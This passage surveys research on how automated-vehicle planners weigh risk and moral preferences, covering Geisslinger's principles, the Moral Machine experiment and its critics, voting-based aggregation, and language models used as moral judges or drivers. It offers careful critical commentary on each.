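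Geisslinger's dissertation defends the choice of principles. It rejects egoism and altruism because both depend on knowing who is in the planner's own car, whereas Rawls asks people to choose without knowing their position. The planner cannot ask for everyone's consent when it makes ten decisions a second, although people could consent to the weights beforehand. Choosing at random would sometimes make the car reject the trajectory it had calculated to be best.

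The survey offers some further support, because some mix of the three principles could explain all nine answers for 81% of the participants, compared with about 7% if the answers were random. But the questions were designed around those principles, so the result can't rule out that other principles matter. About 80% of the participants were men, and Geisslinger acknowledges that the sample wasn't representative. Many people might also reject a compromise that averages their weights.

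The two sides disagree less about who should decide than the dispute suggests. Paulo and Kirchmair write, in a passage Hölzer quotes from their book, that "we the people have to decide". Geisslinger and colleagues want a social consensus to set the weights. The remaining problem is to specify what people would be agreeing to. Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge, in *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles*, later listed value-laden terms that still need a technical definition.

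### Risk from the other driver's seat

Tolksdorf and colleagues raise a different objection, that the planner judges everyone's risk only from its own car's viewpoint. They say it overlooks how road users differ in the harm they would suffer in a collision and in their ability to predict what the other will do. They are wrong about harm, because the harm model gives a cyclist and a driver different values for the same collision, but the planner does ignore how well other people can predict the car.

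Their own planner estimates the risk of each possible collision twice, from the car's viewpoint and from the other road user's, and averages the two:

$$J_{\text{collective}}=\frac{J_{\text{car}}+J_{\text{others}}}{2}$$

This resembles the mean-risk principle, but each person's risk depends partly on how predictable the car is to that person. In one simulation, the car had to merge into a line of vehicles. When the other drivers could predict it well, it accelerated into a narrow gap between the first two. When they were less certain what it would do, it slowed down and merged into a larger gap behind the second vehicle.

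As the left-turn example showed, considering both viewpoints lowered the risk to others by more than it raised the risk to the car itself. The car also lost little progress. At the simulated T-junction, which accounted for 547 of the 683 scenarios, it travelled about 52 metres on average whether it considered both viewpoints or only its own. It averaged 46 metres when it considered only the others' viewpoint and they were very uncertain about the car.

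The method rests on several assumptions:

- the car can forecast other people's movements and knows how uncertain its forecasts are;
- it can estimate how uncertain each of them is about its own movements;
- its movements don't affect the risk of collisions between other road users;
- other people's best guess about its path is the path it has actually planned.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. A driver who hasn't noticed a car in her blind spot expects no car there. The model can make her more uncertain about the car's path, but it can't represent her mistaken belief, which may be the greatest danger when she changes lanes. The uncertainty was also set by hand and was the same for everyone in a scenario. Models of what other drivers expect could replace it, but they are still at an early stage. The simulated reductions in risk therefore show what such a planner could achieve if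 it knew what other drivers expect, which today's cars would have to estimate.

### Scoring people's reasons

Suryana and colleagues start from people's reasons for wanting a car to drive in a certain way. They build on the idea of meaningful human control, under which an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people it affects. Their method scores trajectories that another planner produces.

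Their simulation uses the same three parties as their monitor for a car stuck behind a cyclist. The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants space and no car lingering behind her. She rides at 5 km/h on a road with a double solid line and no oncoming traffic. Each trajectory $T$ gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well it serves each person, and the method combines the scores:

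$$S(T)=B(w)\sum_i w_i\,S_i(T)$$

Here $S_i(T)$ is person $i$'s score and $w_i$ is that person's weight. The balance factor $B(w)$ is meant to discourage engineers from ignoring anyone. It is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 if anyone's weight is zero. But it depends only on the weights, so once engineers have chosen weights above zero, it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number and can't change which one the planner chooses.

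With equal weights, passing the cyclist with a small gap scored highest and staying behind her scored lowest. Larger gaps took the car further over the line, which lowered the policymaker's score. This ranking doesn't show that close passes are fair. With the constant the researchers chose, half a metre less room lowers the cyclist's safety score by less than 10%, and only while the car is near her. A steeper penalty for closeness could have given a wider pass the highest score. The safety score also doesn't include the probability of a collision or how badly it would hurt her.

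Small changes in the weights also changed which option ranked first, and giving the policymaker enough weight kept the car behind the cyclist. Suryana and colleagues say their method doesn't establish which weights are right or whether crossing the line is acceptable. They also note that it treats obeying the law as a matter of degree, while a police officer may judge a manoeuvre as either legal or illegal.

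The method may be more useful for inspecting cars than for steering them. Suryana and colleagues suggest inferring the weights that would explain a chosen trajectory, so that a regulator could examine the car's priorities without seeing the company's code. Watching a car pass one cyclist wouldn't reveal much, because many combinations of weights could lead to the same choice. But if a regulator recorded thousands of passes on roads of different widths, with different numbers of people in the car, it could estimate how much delay the company's software allows to give a cyclist another half metre of space.

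## Can a vehicle learn what to do from people's moral judgements?

Geisslinger took the weights for his planner from a survey of 247 people. This is a small example of moral modelling, in which researchers ask people what a car should do, fit a formula that reproduces their answers, and use the formula to judge situations that the survey didn't cover. They can do this without first settling which moral theory is correct.

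People's moral judgements could, in principle, supply the numbers that traffic law and fixed rules leave open. Suppose people repeatedly choose the better of two ways to overtake a cyclist, which differ in passing distance and delay. If they split evenly between passing immediately at 1.2 metres and waiting 20 seconds to pass at 1.5 metres, they value the extra 30 centimetres about as much as avoiding a 20-second delay. A vehicle's planner could use that rate in its cost function. However, the largest study of this kind asked people about crashes.

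### Forty million answers

The Moral Machine is a website that opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions made there by people in 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, an automated car with failed brakes is about to kill one of two groups of characters, and visitors click on the outcome they prefer. A session has 13 dilemmas.

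The dilemmas varied nine factors. Six described the characters: number, age, gender, fitness, social status, and whether they were people or pets. The other three were whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. Because several factors changed at once, the researchers calculated for each factor how much more often visitors spared one kind of character than the other, averaged over the other factors. For age, the difference was 49 percentage points, so visitors spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%.

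Visitors most strongly favoured people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They only slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers and staying on course over swerving.

The answers also varied between countries. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in one that included Latin America. In countries with more economic inequality, visitors showed a stronger preference for sparing characters of high status. A car that followed local opinion would have to change its priorities at some borders, and would give poor people less protection in more unequal countries.

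Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their visitors chose to take part and may not represent their countries, and that real cars can't know for certain who is in front of them or who will die. For ordinary driving, a bigger limitation is that none of the nine factors was delay, so even a perfect model of all 40 million answers wouldn't show how long a car should wait behind a cyclist.

### Letting people choose equality

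Visitors to the Moral Machine had to pick a group to kill, so they had no direct way to say that age or gender shouldn't matter. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether this restriction affected the results. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed, one factor at a time. About half had to favour one group, and the rest could also choose to treat both groups equally.

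When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was available. Bigman and Gray suggest imagining a Moral Machine that forced people to choose between black and white characters. It might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that people want cars to discriminate by race.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues objected to the wording of the options. In the first two, the car would explicitly kill one group and save the other, while the third mentioned only treating their lives equally. It could just as accurately have been worded as "the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately". Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording with 843 Americans, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal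 features. Large majorities still wanted it to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). But on half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the original wording.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from 585,531 Moral Machine visitors, who had used sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the middle meaning equal treatment. Most of these answers matched the earlier results, including a clear preference for the young. The exception was social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but mostly set the slider to equal treatment. The large number of answers makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because each slider started at a preference estimated from the visitor's choices in the dilemmas, which may have influenced where the visitor left it.

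Both teams found that people want cars to ignore status and save more lives rather than fewer. Their results differ most on age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment with the first wording and 61.1% with the second, while the slider answers favoured the young. If a company trained a planner on such answers, the wording of the question could determine how much protection a child gets.

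### How votes become a choice

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used about 18.3 million Moral Machine comparisons by 1.3 million people to build an automatic decision procedure.

The procedure describes each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many girls or elderly men would die and whether they are crossing legally. It then estimates how much weight each voter gives to each number. If $x$ and $z$ are two outcomes and $\beta$ is a voter's list of weights, the probability that the voter prefers $x$ is

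$$P(x \text{ over } z) = \Phi\big(\beta^{\mathsf{T}}x - \beta^{\mathsf{T}}z\big)$$

Here $\beta^{\mathsf{T}}x$ is the voter's score for $x$, the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by its weight. The function $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the difference between two scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%.

A car couldn't run 1.3 million separate models in an emergency, so Noothigattu and colleagues average the weights from all the voters' models beforehand. The car uses these averages to score each available outcome and picks the one with the highest score. The researchers prove that, once the weights are averaged, this choice would be acceptable under most common voting rules, so nobody has to choose between those rules.

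But averaging is itself a choice about how to count votes. Suppose three voters compare a close pass with a wide one. Two of them score the close pass 1 point higher, and the third, a cyclist, scores the wide pass 3 points higher. The wide pass wins on average by a third of a point. If the car instead counted how often each voter would choose each option, the close pass would win with about 56% of the votes. Averaging gives more influence to people with strong preferences, which could protect a cyclist whom drivers outnumber but could also reward people who exaggerate. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), which extends the method, warns that voters shouldn't be able to gain by lying about their preferences or voting several times.

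In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model picked the same outcome as a count of simulated votes 98.2% of the time when there were two options, and 95.1% when there were ten. Averaging is therefore a good substitute for counting the simulated votes, but these results don't show that the model predicts what real voters would choose. The learning step is harder to check. In a test with 20 artificial voters who each made 30 comparisons, the learned weights led to the correct winner 84.3% of the time. Moral Machine voters made only about 14 comparisons each, and the model had more than twice as many features to learn as in that test. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across voters. That is plausible for careless clicks, but a bias from the design of the questions would remain because it would affect most voters in the same way.

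The system chose between descriptions of dilemmas and never controlled a vehicle. Its designers intended it only for cases where the car can't avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle what to do, so a car would almost never use it. It also treats girls and elderly men as separate categories, which Germany's law on driverless vehicles forbids when harm is unavoidable. The mathematics would work just as well for passing distances and delays if somebody collected people's judgements about those.

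### Judgements about risk

In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) came closer to ordinary driving by replacing certain death with a small risk. They showed people in Germany a picture of an automated car driving between two other road users. Each participant could move the car sideways to any of 99 positions. Moving it towards one road user made a collision with that one more likely, and the overall chance of a collision was lowest in the middle position.

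On average, participants moved the car towards the vehicle with fewer people in it, whereas they would have left it in the middle if they had cared only about avoiding collisions. According to the researchers' regression, changing the numbers of people from equal to five against one shifted the car's position by about 9 of the 99 steps. When participants imagined themselves inside the automated car, the shift was still about 8 steps, even though leaving the middle increased their own risk.

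Some participants saw a cyclist on one side and a car on the other. When the car held one person, participants gave the cyclist slightly more room, although chance could explain the difference. As the number of people in the car increased, participants moved a little closer to the cyclist, but they shifted less than when a car with one person was in the cyclist's place. This bears on whether a car should drive closer to a single cyclist to protect four people in another car.

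Participants might have given the cyclist more room in a realistic scenario. The instructions said that any collision would kill everyone involved, so the cyclist was no more vulnerable than a driver. The automated car also couldn't slow down or drop back, so the answers don't show how much people value time. Only 1,807 of the 4,104 participants answered both control questions correctly. The researchers were right to exclude the others, but a public consultation about risk would have to include people who find risk difficult to understand.

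### Character, rules and results

People also judge driving by more than its results. Suppose one car waits patiently behind a cyclist, then crosses a double line and passes her with plenty of room. Another follows close behind her for a minute before crossing the same line. Both cars break the same rule and nobody gets hurt, but most people would think worse of the second.

The agent-deed-consequence model, from the philosopher Veljko Dubljević and his colleagues, accounts for such differences. In this model, people form separate impressions of a person's character, the act and its results, and combine them into one judgement. In 2023, Dario Cecchini, Dubljević and a colleague argued that trolley cases leave out character and can't be used to study minor everyday situations. They proposed showing people realistic traffic scenes in virtual reality instead. Their proposal was a design for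 experiments, so it didn't yet provide judgements that a planner could use.

A car has no character or motives, so the model needs a substitute for the agent. In 2025, Cecchini and Dubljević adapted it to automated driving by matching the agent to driving style, the deed to compliance with traffic rules and the consequences to the distribution of risk. This gives designers a helpful checklist, because a cost function that counts only collisions would miss tailgating. It still leaves open how much rude driving should count against a few seconds saved. In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) call the model a valuable starting point but say that it often doesn't specify which features of a situation matter.

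Gros and colleagues tried to find those features by surveying 100 people under 35, recruited on a university campus. The researchers started with a list of features based on medical ethics. Participants read pairs of traffic scenes, one life-or-death and one everyday, and rated each feature's relevance from 1 to 5. The table shows some of the average ratings.

| Feature | Life-or-death scenes | Everyday scenes |
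|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the car itself | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Participants thought obeying the law mattered more in everyday scenes than when lives were at stake. This is similar to the legal defence of necessity, which lets a driver break a rule to prevent greater harm. It also suggests that judgements about crashes are a poor guide to everyday driving, because the same people rated the same features quite differently in the two settings.

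Gros and colleagues want to use such features in a weighted sum, like an ordinary cost function, but the ratings can't serve as the weights. Participants rated whether a feature was relevant in a particular scene, not how much of one thing they would give up for another. A planner that used the everyday ratings as weights would treat a scratched bumper as almost as important as an injured person, which the participants surely didn't mean. Gros and colleagues say they were testing their method and didn't want to draw conclusions about specific features. About half of the participants thought the list of features was incomplete, and their suggestions led the researchers to add environmental harm and energy efficiency.

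### Language models as judges

Surveys are slow and can't cover every situation, so some researchers have looked at language models, which learn from huge amounts of human writing. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave written versions of Moral Machine dilemmas to 75 model configurations. Each one judged 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas. Takemoto calculated the strength of its nine preferences and measured how far they were, taken together, from those of the website's visitors. This distance $D$ shrank as the model's size $S$ grew:

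$$D \propto S^{-0.10}$$

A model ten times as large was about 21% closer to the human answers. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times as large. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones. Size explained only about half of the variation between models.

A model that comes closer to those answers doesn't necessarily have better moral judgement. The human benchmark includes the visitors' preference for high-status characters, which they mostly rejected when they used the sliders. A model that ignored status would therefore score lower, even though people say they want status ignored. A model that followed Germany's ban on weighing personal characteristics would score lower still, because it would ignore age. The study also used only text, so it doesn't show how well a model would judge an actual street.

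In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026), Bi, Ma and colleagues let a language model drive in a simulator with guidance from Confucian philosophy. A language model extracted key ideas from 131 classic texts, and the researchers reduced these ideas to ten principles, such as benevolence, moderation and propriety. They then built a library of 135 traffic situations, each with the relevant principles, a line of reasoning and a recommended action. A language model drafted the entries, and a team member with a doctorate in Chinese philosophy corrected them.

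At each step, the system retrieves the three situations in which the surrounding vehicles' positions and speeds were most similar to the current ones. The language model uses them to decide whether to change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on. The system doesn't look up the classics while it drives. The table shows the percentage of simulated runs, each up to 30 decisions long, that ended without a collision.

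| Guidance | Lightest traffic | Medium traffic | Densest traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with Confucian principles | 93.0 | 86.0 | 72.0 |
| Same situations without the principles | 85.5 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Cases with general safety rules | 88.0 | 72.0 | 44.0 |
| Cases without principles, plus an instruction to drive conservatively | 93.0 | 76.0 | 55.0 |

The principles seem to help, although in the densest traffic the five-point gain over the same situations without them could be due to chance. They also made the car slower relative to the traffic around it, so they partly traded time for safety, as the weights in a cost function do.

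A system that crashes in 28% of short runs is far from ready for real roads, and it has driven only on simulated highways. Counting collisions also doesn't test whether the driving was benevolent or fair, because a car could avoid every collision by forcing others to brake and still get a perfect score. To test for benevolence and fairness, researchers would have to measure how the car's choices affected the risk to other people.

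### Whose judgement counts?

Even if researchers could measure moral judgements perfectly, people may want different things as citizens and as passengers. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported six online surveys of Americans. In one, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Respondents approved of such cars and wanted others to buy them, but for themselves they preferred a car that protected its passengers.

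Participants also disliked the idea of the government requiring self-sacrifice. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying an automated car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. The researchers warned that regulation could therefore increase casualties by delaying a safer technology. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reproduces their paper with notes.

The dilemma may be less severe in ordinary driving. Krügel and Uhl's participants accepted extra risk to themselves to protect a larger group, perhaps because a small risk is easier to accept than certain death. But they were only moving a picture of a car on a screen, and people might be less generous on a real road. Driverless taxis also change the problem, because passengers don't choose the software and may not know how it divides risk. The company still has a reason to favour passengers over a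 cyclist, because passengers pay for the ride.

In their 2017 paper "The Ethical Knob", the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed letting the car's user decide, as a person does when driving. The knob is a control that runs from altruistic, which puts other people first, through impartial to egoistic, which puts the car's passengers first.

Every owner has a reason to choose the egoistic setting, even though they are all at greater risk if everyone does. Suppose everyone's risk is 10 units when all cars are impartial. An owner who switches to egoistic lowers her own risk by 2 units, but if all the other owners switch, her risk rises by 5. She is better off switching whatever the others do, yet if every owner switches, each owner's risk is 13. A cyclist has no setting to change, so her risk rises to 15.

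A knob that passengers adjust would be acceptable for choices that affect only them, such as giving up some comfort to arrive sooner. It could also let them give other road users more room than the law requires. But a passenger has no more right than an engineer to decide alone how much risk a cyclist should bear.

### Is what people prefer right?

The main objection to this approach is that a majority can be wrong. A survey showing that most people would spare a young pedestrian before an old one doesn't establish that a car should. Awad and colleagues agree that public preferences shouldn't necessarily decide policy, but they write that policymakers need to know them because people won't buy or tolerate cars programmed with ethics they reject.

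Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, give public opinion a larger but still limited role. They adopt a method by the philosopher Julian Savulescu and colleagues called collective reflective equilibrium in practice. Hölzer explains in his review of the book that, under this method, a policy gains support the more it reflects public preferences and the better it fits established moral theories. Preferences count only if they come from well-designed studies, for instance ones that include an option for equal treatment. Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker.

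Age is an example of how this method works. The Moral Machine found a strong preference for sparing the young, but most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted equal treatment. Moral theories also conflict: a utilitarian may favour people with more years left to live, while a follower of Kant would reject any distinction based on personal features. Human rights law generally forbids age discrimination, so Paulo and Kirchmair conclude that cars should ignore age. The method can therefore reject a popular preference, which partly answers the objection.

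Paulo and Kirchmair are confident that people want cars to save the greater number, partly because of Bigman and Gray's second survey, in which 81.6% reportedly favoured this. Hölzer suspects that the figures were reversed and that 81.6% actually preferred equal treatment. Paulo and Kirchmair are probably right, because Awad and colleagues write in their reply that the number of lives was the only question on which equal treatment was not the most common answer, and Bigman and Gray write that only the question about law-breaking produced a substantially different result in the second survey.

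Hölzer's other criticisms are stronger. The method doesn't specify how much weight public opinion should have compared with moral theory. Human rights may not add an independent reason, because they often overlap with some moral theories. They can also rule out some policies without determining which of the remaining ones to choose.

This last weakness matters most in ordinary driving. Passing a cyclist at either 1.2 or 1.5 metres is compatible with human rights, and no major moral theory specifies the distance. Public judgement has a stronger claim to decide here, because there may be no single correct answer. But most voters are not regular cyclists, and they could vote for a distance that saves them time but puts cyclists at greater risk. Hansson's condition that a system of risks must be fair to the people exposed would have to limit the majority's choice.

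People would also need a question they can understand. Few can say what would justify a 1 in 100 million chance of a crash, but they could consider a fleet's total effect. In the earlier example, a fleet that passed cyclists slightly closer 10 billion times caused about 100 extra crashes. If each pass saved one passenger two seconds, people could decide whether saving about 630 years of travel time justifies those crashes.

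A small, well-informed group might answer that better than millions of website visitors. Some of Noothigattu's team worked on a version of their voting method for a food charity in Pittsburgh, where the voters are a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff who know how the charity works. A similar group voting on passing distances could include cyclists, taxi passengers and other drivers. Before voting, they could hear how many crashes each distance would cause.
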